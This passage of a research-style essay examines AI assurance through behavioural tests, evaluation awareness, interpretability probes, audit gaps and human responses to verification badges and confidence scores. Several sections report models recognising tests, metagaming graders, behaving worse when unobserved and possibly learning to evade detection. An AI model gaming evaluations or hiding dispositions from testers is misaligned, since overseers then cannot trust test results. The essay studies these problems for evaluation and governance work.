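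If an assistant with a harmful disposition would pass a test as often as one without it, a pass is no evidence that the disposition is absent, just as a pass from a scanner that clears bad files as often as good ones is no evidence that a file is good. But this requires the assistant to hide the disposition perfectly. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an assistant has the disposition, and that an assistant with it reveals it in 1% of tests. After 300 independent clean tests, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If such an assistant reveals it in only one test in 10,000, the chance after 300 clean tests is still 4.9%.

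She doesn't know which kind of assistant she has. If the original 5% is split evenly between assistants that occasionally reveal their disposition and assistants that never do, clean tests can lower the total to no less than about 2.6%. Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests can't establish that a disposition is absent, but tests can rule out dispositions that occasionally appear in behaviour, and those may well be the more common kind.

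The argument also applies to a model that hides nothing. An assistant that leaks the client list only when an email contains certain wording will not leak it in any test that lacks that wording. More varied tests will help in that case, but they help much less if the assistant behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's recognition that it may be in a test evaluation awareness. One measure of it is how often the model's written reasoning mentions this possibility. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this share rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also gives 20.6% for the experimental training, but its starting figure of 1–2% is for a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The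 final figure is therefore better supported than the size of the rise.

Such figures also depend heavily on the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an Apollo finding that the same Claude model reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to provoke scheming. It also cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the share rose from 20% to 80% during training. The paper treats all such counts as lower bounds, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

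Li and colleagues therefore collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each of 12 models up to five direct questions about whether a record came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

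A model can appear better or worse at spotting tests because of the writing style in the comparison set, a flaw the paper partly corrects. All the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and overall 11.25% of the variation in ratings of real conversations came from which model had written them.

A model trying to hide something wouldn't need to tell tests from real use correctly every time. An AUROC of 0.89 means it ranks about one pair in nine wrongly, but it could behave well whenever there was any doubt and misbehave only in the few cases that were unmistakably real. The calculation above depends on how often a model confidently mistakes a test for real use, which an AUROC doesn't measure.

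Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests but left open whether they act on that recognition. Some models do act on it. Hobbhahn reports that models behaved badly in secret more often when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

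Other results suggest that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. This gap is the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it appears to be observed. The paper also cites a finding that mentioning a test has only a limited effect on what models then do. So a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but someone has to check this for each model.

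### Models that learn to satisfy a test

A model can learn to treat tests differently without anything like an intention to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If reasoning about the grader raises the score, training strengthens that reasoning too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this metagaming. According to a comment under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the experimental run with the 20.6% figure was part of OpenAI's o3 training, before any safety training.

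*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that gets a direct instruction together with a hint that something else will earn the reward. Over the course of training, the model increasingly followed the hint. For the office manager, the equivalent would be an assistant that had learned to produce whatever gets approved, which isn't always what she asked for.

Reasoning about the grader can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI describes tests in which a model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model may correctly work out that it is being tested but comply because it wrongly concludes that the grader rewards obedience. By the end of training, the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test.

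*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* examines the published transcripts and questions whether they support Schoen and Nitishinskaya's interpretation. The two researchers have replied that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that successful cheating remained very rare in the training they studied. They think metagaming matters because a model would need this kind of reasoning to evade monitoring.

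A pass is less informative if the developer has already used the test to find faults and trained the model until they no longer appeared. The model may have lost the disposition, or it may have learned not to show it during the test. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, since those models may have learned to evade detection.

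That could look like a position no evidence could satisfy, with faults as good news and their absence as bad. But METR's worry depends on how the faults disappeared. It gives OpenAI credit for not training against the model's written reasoning, which would teach a model to conceal its intentions, and for monitoring its internal use closely. An evaluator who knew that these practices had continued would have more reason to believe a clean record. METR says that confirming this takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide. (OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

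### Whether evidence from inside the model would help

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well. They propose a trial with three kinds of evidence. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's internal activity. Activation patching replaces part of that activity with activity from a different input to find which parts produce a behaviour. A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant structure appeared during safety training. An outside verifier would reproduce all three in secure hardware and publish the outcome, even if it was a failure.

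In some experiments, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. If a probe worked this well on the manager's assistant, a clean reading would cut the odds that a response was deceptive by a factor of roughly 20 to 100. But to measure a probe's accuracy, researchers need responses they already know to be deceptive. They have no such examples for a disposition that nobody has discovered, and a model whose deception involved different internal patterns could produce the same probe readings as an honest model.

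Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the most serious objection to their proposal. They answer that three agreeing kinds of evidence are more convincing than one, which is true only if the three can fail separately. In their design, the before-and-after comparison may reuse the direction that the probe found, so a mistake in the probe could carry over to the comparison.

The trial also covers a narrower claim than the one that motivates it. Each claim must have the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", where Φ is behaviour the verifier can check, such as refusing detailed help with biological weapons. This is a claim about how often the model does Φ, with some explanation of the mechanism. Success would show that the refusals have an identifiable internal cause, but it wouldn't show that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the trial fails, governments should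 narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

Internal evidence may be more useful for improving behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a linear probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed the internal signals for this distinction and the models' safety-related behaviour also changed. A tester with access to these signals could suppress them and repeat the test. If the model still behaved well, it would be less likely that it had passed because it recognised the test.

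### The audit gap

Few outside evaluators have such access. Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the difference between the access a law or code assumes and the access independent verifiers can get. Their scale of access runs from observing behaviour, through reading documents and partial access to a model's internals, to full access and then state inspection. They assess 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and companies' own safety frameworks. Sixteen are amber, meaning verifiers could close the gap with better access arrangements. Three are red, meaning the necessary access isn't in use at scale. Singapore's toolkit is partly green, and a United Nations resolution has no rating.

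The inventory is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts, and one of the three instruments rated red is a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. The rating of its successor, SB-53, doesn't follow from their definition. SB-53 accepts behavioural tests and documents as evidence, which outside evaluators can often obtain, so by the definition there is little or no gap. They rate it red because this evidence couldn't establish that a model lacks dangerous tendencies. By their own account, the law explicitly requires a report on catastrophic risks and prompt notice of serious incidents, but they read the report as assuming that the model lacks such tendencies.

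Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many of these instruments may deliberately ask for a documented process because nobody can verify the outcome with certainty.

### Authorising a use instead of the whole model

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) think that relying on such processes is right. They accept that understanding a model's internals can make its use safer, but in their view it is a fallacy to make that understanding the decisive condition for allowing the use. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

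They also argue that permission should cover a particular use, because a model's ability varies unpredictably between similar tasks. A good test result on one task is therefore a poor reason to authorise the model for another. They cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management problem, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer.

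Their measure, Verification Coverage, has six components. The last column of the table applies it to the office manager's assistant after she has switched off approvals.

| Component | Question | Suggested evidence | The invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the authorised task? | Share of requests inside the declared scope | Nobody has declared a scope |
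| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs, even as models improve? | A check on each output, and data on how well checkers keep up | No check since she switched off approvals |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice later failures or drift? | A statistically valid monitoring plan | No plan, only complaints |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | A name in the deployment record | The firm |
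| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented route, with response times and outcomes | Customers can phone, but nobody keeps a record |
| Revocation readiness | Has someone decided in advance when to restrict or stop the use? | Set triggers, a named decision-maker and the time taken to act | Nothing decided |

Each component v scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if not. The overall result for a deployment d is the lowest of the six:

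VC(d) = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆).

If any required component scores 0, the deployment isn't authorised, however good the other scores are. The manager's assistant therefore scores 0, and a badge of 96 on the invoice file can't raise that. An institution may also publish a weighted average, but only beside the full profile. Passing makes a deployment eligible for approval but doesn't oblige anyone to approve it. Somebody still has to decide how much evidence is needed for a 1, for example what share of requests must fall within scope. Konrad and colleagues don't claim to have validated the measure.

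Konrad and colleagues apply the six components to existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and rate each component in each field as high, medium or low. Every field has at least one low rating. In medicine, monitoring is rated low because only 62 of 692 approved AI devices (9.0%) came with a forward-looking study of performance after release. If a low rating counts as a zero, none of the five fields would pass. The measure is therefore stricter than the institutions they cite as precedents, so society's long experience with those institutions doesn't show that the measure is workable.

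They concede that looking inside a model is probably the most direct way to detect hidden objectives, but reply that detection isn't control. They cite a medical study in which a model's internal activity identified hazards 53 percentage points more often than its answers did. This is a good reason not to rely on internal evidence to correct a model. It is a weaker reply when the decision is whether to use the model at all, because an operator who detects a hidden objective can refuse to use the model.

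The comparison with surgeons works best when harms are noticed, happen one at a time and are small enough to learn from. A surgeon's bad habit affects that surgeon's patients, but a fault in a widely used model can appear in every copy at once. Seth and Sankarapu make a related point about aviation and medical devices, where engineers know the main ways things fail and physics or chemistry limits the conditions of use.

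Most of the office manager's mail suits the approach that Konrad and colleagues recommend. If a clumsy reminder brings a complaint, she can apologise and switch approvals back on. But switching approvals back on won't recover a leaked client list, so the mail server's block on outside addresses is more useful against leaks than further tests of the assistant.

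## How people respond to badges, certificates and scores

When the office manager saw the score of 96, she turned off the setting that required her approval for outgoing mail. Her decision may have involved all three effects that a badge can have. It can raise stated trust, which is how much she says she trusts the assistant when asked. It can lead her to delegate more, such as by letting the assistant send mail by itself. It can also lead her to check less, such as by no longer reading drafts. These effects don't always occur together. She could let the assistant send mail freely and read copies in the evening, or she could keep the approval step and approve drafts without reading them.

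Stated trust is the easiest to measure, because a questionnaire is enough, but it matters least to the firm's customers. A stray address gets through because nobody read the draft, regardless of how much trust the manager would have reported.

### A robo-adviser with a certificate or a proof

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, measured both stated trust and delegation. They recruited 533 people in Germany through an online panel and analysed the answers of 520. Each participant imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to hand over to an adviser at an online bank. (The paper's abstract gives the sum as €10,000, but the experiment used €100,000.) The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four advisers:

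- a robo-adviser, which is a program that invests people's money, with no information about how anyone had checked it;
- the same robo-adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars;
- the same robo-adviser with a mathematical proof that it took clients' preferences into account correctly;
- a certified human adviser called Holger Müller.

Such a proof might show that the program recommends a low-risk portfolio to every risk-averse client, but it wouldn't show that the portfolio will make money. The researchers expected trust and investment to be lowest for the unchecked robo-adviser, higher for the certified one and highest for the verified one.

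| Adviser | Stated trust (1–5) | Felt understanding (1–5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-adviser, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Stated trust didn't rise. The differences in trust between the three robo-advisers were far from significant (the p-value appears as .520 in one place in the paper and .580 in another), and so were the differences in mistrust and perceived dependability. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −0.34 to +0.10 for the proof's effect on trust, so the proof is unlikely to have raised trust by more than a tenth of a point.

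The investment results are harder to interpret. People with the verified robo-adviser invested a median of €65,000, compared with €50,000 for the other two. The paper's title is a question about whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", but the difference isn't significant in a comparison of means (p = .538) or in a rank-based test (p = .417), which suits such uneven data better. The verified group's mean was about €4,300 higher than the unchecked group's, with a 95% interval from roughly €3,200 lower to €11,900 higher, so the proof may have had no effect on investment or quite a large one.

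Medians are especially unstable here because participants favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000. If 51 people invest €50,000 and 50 invest €80,000, the median is €50,000. If one person then switches to €80,000, the median rises to €80,000, while the mean rises by less than €300. Nobody has yet established that investment rose. If it did, and trust didn't, the reason might be that seals affect behaviour without people noticing, as Tausch and colleagues suggest.

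The clearest effect was on felt understanding, meaning how well people thought they knew how the robo-adviser worked, what it was for and what its limits were. Felt understanding was higher with the verified adviser than with the unchecked one (p < .001). Tausch and colleagues see this as a benefit, but they didn't test whether participants actually understood the verified adviser better. If participants didn't, the result is worrying, because people who think they already know a system's limits have less reason to look for them.

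The descriptions also included caveats that a marketplace badge usually lacks. Participants read that the certificate did not ensure the robo-adviser worked correctly, and that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. A score such as "96/100", shown without such caveats, might have had more effect.

In the last part of the experiment, half the participants learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. The average dependability rating was 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, and trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations, even though the text attributed the result partly to the market. A single outcome affected trust far more than a certificate or a proof did. The researchers had also predicted that a loss would reduce trust more when the adviser came with a certificate or a proof, but they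 found no clear sign of this.

A few weeks without apparent problems may similarly do more than the badge to convince the office manager that the assistant is reliable, but by the rule of three they are weak evidence too.

### Why studies of labels disagree

An earlier experiment by an overlapping group of researchers had a similar result. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally didn't affect trust, although trust did increase among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Of all the types of seal, participants understood verification seals least but wanted them most, so an operator may ask for a seal without knowing what it covers.

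Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, contrast the null result with an experiment by Scharowski et al. (2023), reported in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, in which labels increased users' trust. Research on online shops has also been mixed. Fischer and colleagues note that one group reported no effect of labels on trust in 2008 and a strong effect some years later.

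Part of the disagreement may come from who issues the label. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports that the choice of certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness more than any other feature of a certificate, while the criteria and the frequency of certification had a moderate effect. This is a problem if operators need to attend to scope, because the criteria determine what a pass means. But participants did respond to what the certifier had examined. For high-risk uses, they put more trust in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for the process of developing it. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the company's wider management of AI worked best.

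Another explanation is that labels matter only when people start with little trust. *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point* (Adam, Niehage and colleagues, 2020) tested web seals on 240 participants. Seals made a website seem more trustworthy if initial trust in it was below a certain level, called the trust tipping point, but had no significant effect above it. A further paper by Adam, Lins and colleagues extends this to registering on a website, which is at least close to delegation. Certificates didn't make users more likely to register on websites above the threshold.

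The proposal is plausible, but it can explain almost any null result after the fact, because one can always say that trust was already high enough. To test it, researchers have to measure trust without the label and say beforehand where they expect the threshold. The unchecked robo-adviser scored 3.16 on a scale whose midpoint is 3, and nobody knows whether that is above or below the threshold. Fischer and colleagues also describe the theory differently, saying that labels work best at moderate levels of trust and have less effect at both extremes.

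The two versions differ on the office manager's case. A file from an unknown publisher probably starts with little trust. A badge should greatly increase trust in such a file if there is a single threshold, but it might have hardly any effect if labels matter less at both extremes of trust. The single threshold would be more worrying, because badges would then influence operators most when they know least about the publisher and are least likely to suspect a false pass. It would also mean that an experiment on a bank's robo-adviser could find no effect while badges were changing decisions on a marketplace.

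### Scores that change decisions but not stated trust

Researchers have found clearer effects on behaviour when an AI system attaches a confidence score to each answer. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. Participants made a first choice alone, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, but its average displayed confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

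Participants adopted the AI's advice at a rate of 57% when its confidence scores were accurate, 70% when they were inflated and 40% when they were deflated. Misuse, or adopting wrong advice, rose from 28% with accurate scores to 41% with inflated ones. The advice improved participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the scores were accurate, but by only 7.2 points when they were inflated and 6.5 when they were deflated.

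Stated trust in the AI's overall capability did not differ significantly, averaging 5.19 with accurate scores and 5.22 with inflated ones, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference of around 0.4 points. Only 26% of the people who saw inflated scores recognised that the AI was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. A questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect on their decisions. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. Misuse fell, but participants also rejected more good advice, so the overall results were no better.

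In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an AAAI-26 conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles. Participants again answered first, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right exactly half the time. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles (high confidence when it was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and showed medium confidence on five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with reversed ones.

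They also measured automation bias, which they define as a tendency to follow incorrect AI advice instead of rejecting it. For cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, their index compares the odds of giving up the right answer with the odds of keeping it. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice had a high-confidence label and 0.14 when it had a low-confidence label. Both values are below 1, so people kept a correct answer more often than they gave it up, even when the label was confident.

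The opposite error, ignoring correct advice, was more common. A similar index for correct advice that contradicted a participant's wrong answer was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence. People mostly ignored good advice when it was shown with low confidence. This is a reason not to make every score look doubtful in response to misleading badges.

Fregosi and colleagues attribute the harm to miscalibration, but participants could see only the confidence label, not whether it was miscalibrated. Wrong advice given with high confidence is miscalibrated by definition, so for wrong advice the "high confidence" and "miscalibrated" figures come from the same puzzles and are identical. The simplest reading is that people followed confident labels and ignored hesitant ones, which helped when the labels were right and hurt when they weren't. All participants also saw the same puzzles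 in the same order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles themselves.

Unlike a badge, a confidence score changes from answer to answer, and people may compare one score with the next. The office manager saw only one number. If she read 96 as a 96% chance that the file was fine, she was slightly too pessimistic, because 98.9% of passed files are good at the invented marketplace's error rates. But that figure applies only to the file, and she used the score to make a decision about the assistant.

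### What people think a verification mark proves

People have long read marks as evidence of things the marks don't cover. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but consumers who saw it expected better products. Houston and Taylor called this an expectation gap. This response is closer to trust transference than anything in the experiments on AI labels, since consumers applied a finding about how a shop was run to the goods it sold.

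The blue badges on social media are a more familiar case. Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta*, surveyed 1,600 people in the United States after the rules for these badges had changed. Twitter had once checked well-known users' identities against a government document. By the time of the survey, anyone could get its badge by paying a monthly fee and confirming a phone number. Facebook had also opened its badge to anyone who paid, but still checked identity documents.

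The researchers asked participants to describe in their own words how a platform verifies accounts. Of those asked about Twitter, 56% mentioned payment, but 25% still said that Twitter confirmed users' identities. Of those asked about Facebook, 54% correctly said that it confirmed identities, but only 10% mentioned the fee. Another 17% said they didn't know Facebook's policy, and one of them wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it has been adequately verified". Only 2.7% of those asked about Twitter and 3.7% of those asked about Facebook described the badge as a sign that an account was a reliable source. These answers show only what came to mind first, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

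Before asking participants to define the badge, Powers and colleagues showed each of them two contradictory posts, for example about whether there was a bomb threat at a shopping plaza. Only one post came from an account with a badge. That account seemed more credible to 44% of participants and the other to 24%, while 32% thought either could be right. Many people who would not define the badge as a sign of reliability therefore still leaned towards the account that had one.

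Trusting a badge can be reasonable. The two accounts in the bomb example both claimed to be the same police department, so a real identity check would help show which one was genuine. The other pair of posts came from two doctors who disagreed about the risks of coffee, and there proof of identity is much weaker evidence of who is right. Participants favoured the badge more in the police case, which suggests that some of them were thinking about what it meant.

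Participants paid less attention to which platform had issued the badge. The share who favoured the account with the badge was 43.8% for Twitter and 44.0% for Facebook, although one platform checked documents and the other checked a phone number. The verification rules made a difference only once the researchers spelled them out. When participants read an invented policy and looked at the same posts again, 78% favoured the account with the badge if the policy required a government document, compared with 72% if it required only a phone number or email address.

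Drawing attention to verification seems to have had a larger effect than any detail of the policy. After participants described the badge and read a policy, about three quarters favoured the account with the badge, up from 44%. The researchers don't treat this as a clean before-and-after comparison, because their own questions had drawn participants' attention to the badge. They warn that someone could exploit the effect by pointing to a badge that rests on a weak check. A marketplace that prints "passed, 96/100" at the top of a page also draws attention to verification, usually without stating the policy behind it.

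The survey measured beliefs about accounts and posts, but not whether a badge makes people less likely to look for a second source, much as an operator might drop a check after a passing score.

### When distrust spreads from one device to others

If the manager's trust in the invoice file spread to the assistant, she was treating the two as one thing. Aviation psychologists have studied a related habit, which they call system-wide trust, where people judge several automated aids as one unit. They call it component-specific trust when people judge each aid by its own record.

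*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes three experiments in which people watched gauges for faults, and each gauge had an automated aid. In an experiment by Keller and Rice, participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, and participants could follow or ignore them. One unreliable aid reduced trust in the reliable one. The sample was small and came from a single university, and the faulty aid made up half of the system.

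Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an aid that sometimes missed a fault, and again found that the imperfect aid affected how participants treated the others. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight gauges, where one aid was either 100% or 70% reliable, and distrust still spread. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also combined one 70% reliable aid with seven perfect ones. They measured separately whether participants acted on an aid's alarms and whether they left a gauge alone when its aid was silent. False alarms from the faulty aid damaged both kinds of behaviour towards the perfect aids more than missed faults did.

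After these experiments on behavior, Rice and colleagues used questionnaires to test whether the effect also appears in imagined situations. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight, either with or without the oxygen masks dropping by mistake, and then rate their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car with or without a faulty low-fuel light. In both surveys, trust also fell in devices the scenario didn't mention. The published significance tests average the failed device with the other four, so on their own they don't show how much of the loss spread. People who felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust in the other devices, while age, income, education and experience with automation did not predict the loss.

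For a master's thesis, *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, Atchley (2023) had participants supervise three automated tasks that looked different and did different jobs. When the automation for one task, which involved animals, became less reliable, trust fell for that task only. Atchley concludes that distrust may not spread between dissimilar tasks, but warns that a coding problem in another task compromised the findings.

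Oxygen masks and landing gear are also dissimilar, so the thesis extends the gauge experiments but conflicts with the surveys. The results may differ because people who imagine a flight know nothing else about the landing gear, while Atchley's participants could watch each task themselves. If so, trust and distrust should spread most when people have no direct experience of the other parts. The office manager had no such experience if she had only just installed her assistant.

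All of these results concern distrust that spreads from a faulty device, whereas a badge could do harm by spreading trust from a sound one. The theory implies that this should happen. Someone who judged the eight aids as a single unit would go by their average reliability, which is

(7 × 100% + 70%) / 8 = 96.25%.

This person would trust each perfect aid slightly too little, by less than 4 percentage points, and the faulty aid far too much, by about 26. To detect this unearned trust, researchers would have to compare how people use a 70% reliable aid among perfect ones with how they use the same aid alone. Rice and colleagues report no such result in any of the experiments they describe. The spread of distrust does not show that trust spreads too, because bad events generally affect people more strongly than good ones. The evidence for trust transference therefore comes more from the expectation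 gap with web seals than from the experiments with gauges.

### Automation bias and complacency

Two mechanisms could explain how a badge leads to missed errors. In automation bias, a person has the relevant information but defers to the machine anyway. The office manager would show this bias if she noticed an unfamiliar address in a draft but let it pass because the file had scored 96. In complacency, a person monitors a system less closely than they should because it has seemed reliable. A complacent manager wouldn't have opened the draft at all. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who didn't notice that their ship was off course before it ran aground, are a better example of complacency than of automation bias.

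A clearer warning inside the draft won't help a manager who doesn't open it. If she reads the draft but defers to the score, reminding her to look won't help either. An observer could tell these problems apart by counting how many drafts she opens and how many errors she misses in the ones she opens.

The experiments on confidence scores provide evidence only of automation bias. Fregosi and colleagues and Li and colleagues both had participants answer every question before seeing any advice. Participants therefore couldn't skip the work when the AI seemed confident, so the experiments couldn't show complacency. The robo-adviser experiment gave people no way to inspect the adviser's decisions, so it couldn't show reduced checking either. None of the studies of labels, seals or displayed confidence described here measured how many checks people skipped, although skipped checks are probably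 the most direct way a badge leads to harm.

Theories of persuasion give some reason to expect this effect. Tausch and colleagues draw on the elaboration likelihood model, in which people either work through an argument or rely on cues that take little effort. A label can be such a cue, but it can also prompt closer thought. Workload probably affects which happens. With three hundred messages waiting, the manager is more likely to treat the score as a reason to move on than to ask what the scanner checked.

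Checking somewhat less after a passing scan is reasonable and isn't a sign of bias. In the invented marketplace, about one unscanned file in 20 is bad, compared with about one passed file in 90. An hour spent reading passed files will therefore turn up less than a quarter as many bad files as an hour spent reading unscanned ones, and a busy manager may have better uses for the time. She makes a mistake when she drops a check on something the scan didn't cover, such as the messages the assistant writes.

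The same figures show how sensible behaviour could turn into complacency. The manager could read 62 passed files and still have an even chance of finding nothing wrong. After reading that many files without finding an error, few people would read the next one carefully. Metere relies on a similar assumption in arguing for fewer approval prompts. If weeks without problems build trust as strongly as the imagined investment gains did, a badge might need only a small initial effect, enough to persuade an operator to try the assistant without supervision. No experiment described here followed people long enough to test this.

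### From consumers to professional operators

Most of the participants in these studies were members of the public who made a few choices on a website. An operator has real customers, uses the same assistant every day and may have to explain a mistake to an employer. Operators may therefore trust a badge more or less than the participants did. Having to answer for mistakes gives them a reason to read the report behind the badge, but a heavy workload and a long run without errors give them reasons not to.

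Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had nothing to win or lose, and that this may have made the adviser's quality seem unimportant. They think professional buyers might make better use of formal verification because they would be able and willing to learn what it means, but they haven't tested this yet. Rice and colleagues likewise leave open whether trained pilots would respond as their survey participants did.

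The nearest thing to evidence from professionals is a set of interviews by Fischer and colleagues with 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, including software developers, a data scientist, a maintenance manager and the head of a start-up. The interviewees looked at prototype labels, styled like the energy labels on household appliances, that summarised an image-recognition model's predictive quality and use of resources. As in the consumer studies, the credibility of the labelling authority strongly influenced trust. One interviewee said that the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately" and saved a lot of time. Saving time is a good reason to have labels, but it can also mean that people stop doing their own checks. The interviews show only what practitioners say they would do, and the labels covered quality and efficiency rather than safety.

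Expertise doesn't seem to fully protect people from over-trust. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were professionals, and even the blogger who tested lean-zip overstated how much of it was verified. Experts may well make fewer such mistakes than the public, but we can't tell from these cases how many fewer.

The office manager falls between the two groups because she has an operator's responsibilities but only a consumer's knowledge of security. The survey of verification badges is probably a fair guide to how she would read "passed, 96/100", but less useful for predicting what she would do in her third month with the assistant, when she has seen hundreds of acceptable messages and has other work waiting.

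Researchers could study this directly by giving operators the same instruction file with or without a badge, planting a few errors in the assistant's drafts, and recording who turns off approvals, who opens the drafts and who catches the errors. If 30% of operators turned off approvals when the file had no badge and 45% did when it had one, about 160 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which is fewer people in total than took part in the robo-adviser experiment.

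## Who seeks certification and who pays the certifier

Sellers know that badges influence buyers. The invented marketplace scans every file, as OpenClaw does, so its publishers have no choice about the check. But many certificates are voluntary, and the company decides whether to apply, often chooses the certifier, and pays for the certification. Knowing the check's error rates is then not enough to judge what a badge is worth, because bad sellers may apply more often than good ones and the certifier may have reasons to be lenient with its customers.

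### When bad sellers want the badge most

Adverse selection happens when one side of a deal knows something the other doesn't, and the people who most want the deal are those the other side would least want. Bad drivers, for example, want more car insurance than good ones. Badges can have the same problem because sellers know whether their product is sound and buyers don't. Buyers take a badge as a good sign and spend more with sellers who have one. An honest seller gains something from a badge but can also win customers with a good record. A seller with something to hide may gain much more, because careful buyers would otherwise stay away. If the badge is cheap and the check is weak, this seller has the strongest reason to apply, and bad sellers become more common among badge holders.

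Suppose a badge is optional in a market with 950 good sellers and 50 bad ones, and the certifier has the invented scanner's error rates, passing 95% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones. Even with those rates fixed, the share of badge holders who are bad depends on who applies. If everyone applies, it is about 1.1%. If all the bad sellers but only a fifth of the good ones apply, the badge goes to 10 bad sellers and about 180 good ones, and the share rises to about 5.2%. That is almost the same as the 5% in the whole market, so the badge is useless to a buyer. If only a tenth of the good sellers apply, the share is about 10%, and a buyer would do better to avoid the badge.

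A badge still separates good sellers from bad ones if it costs the bad ones more than it earns them, and the good ones less. Let G be what a badge would earn a good seller, B what it would earn a bad one, and c an application fee that everyone pays, pass or fail. With pass rates t for good applicants and f for bad ones, only good sellers have a reason to apply if

fB < c < tG.

If G is €1,000 and B is €3,000, any fee between €600 and €950 attracts good sellers and deters bad ones. If B is €5,000, a bad seller can expect €1,000 from applying, so any fee that good sellers will pay attracts bad sellers too. No fee can separate the two groups once B is more than t/f (here 4.75) times G. If the fee covers five independent attempts, that limit falls to about 1.5. A penalty for sellers who later turn out to be bad can help, since good sellers would rarely pay it.

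### TRUSTe's privacy seals

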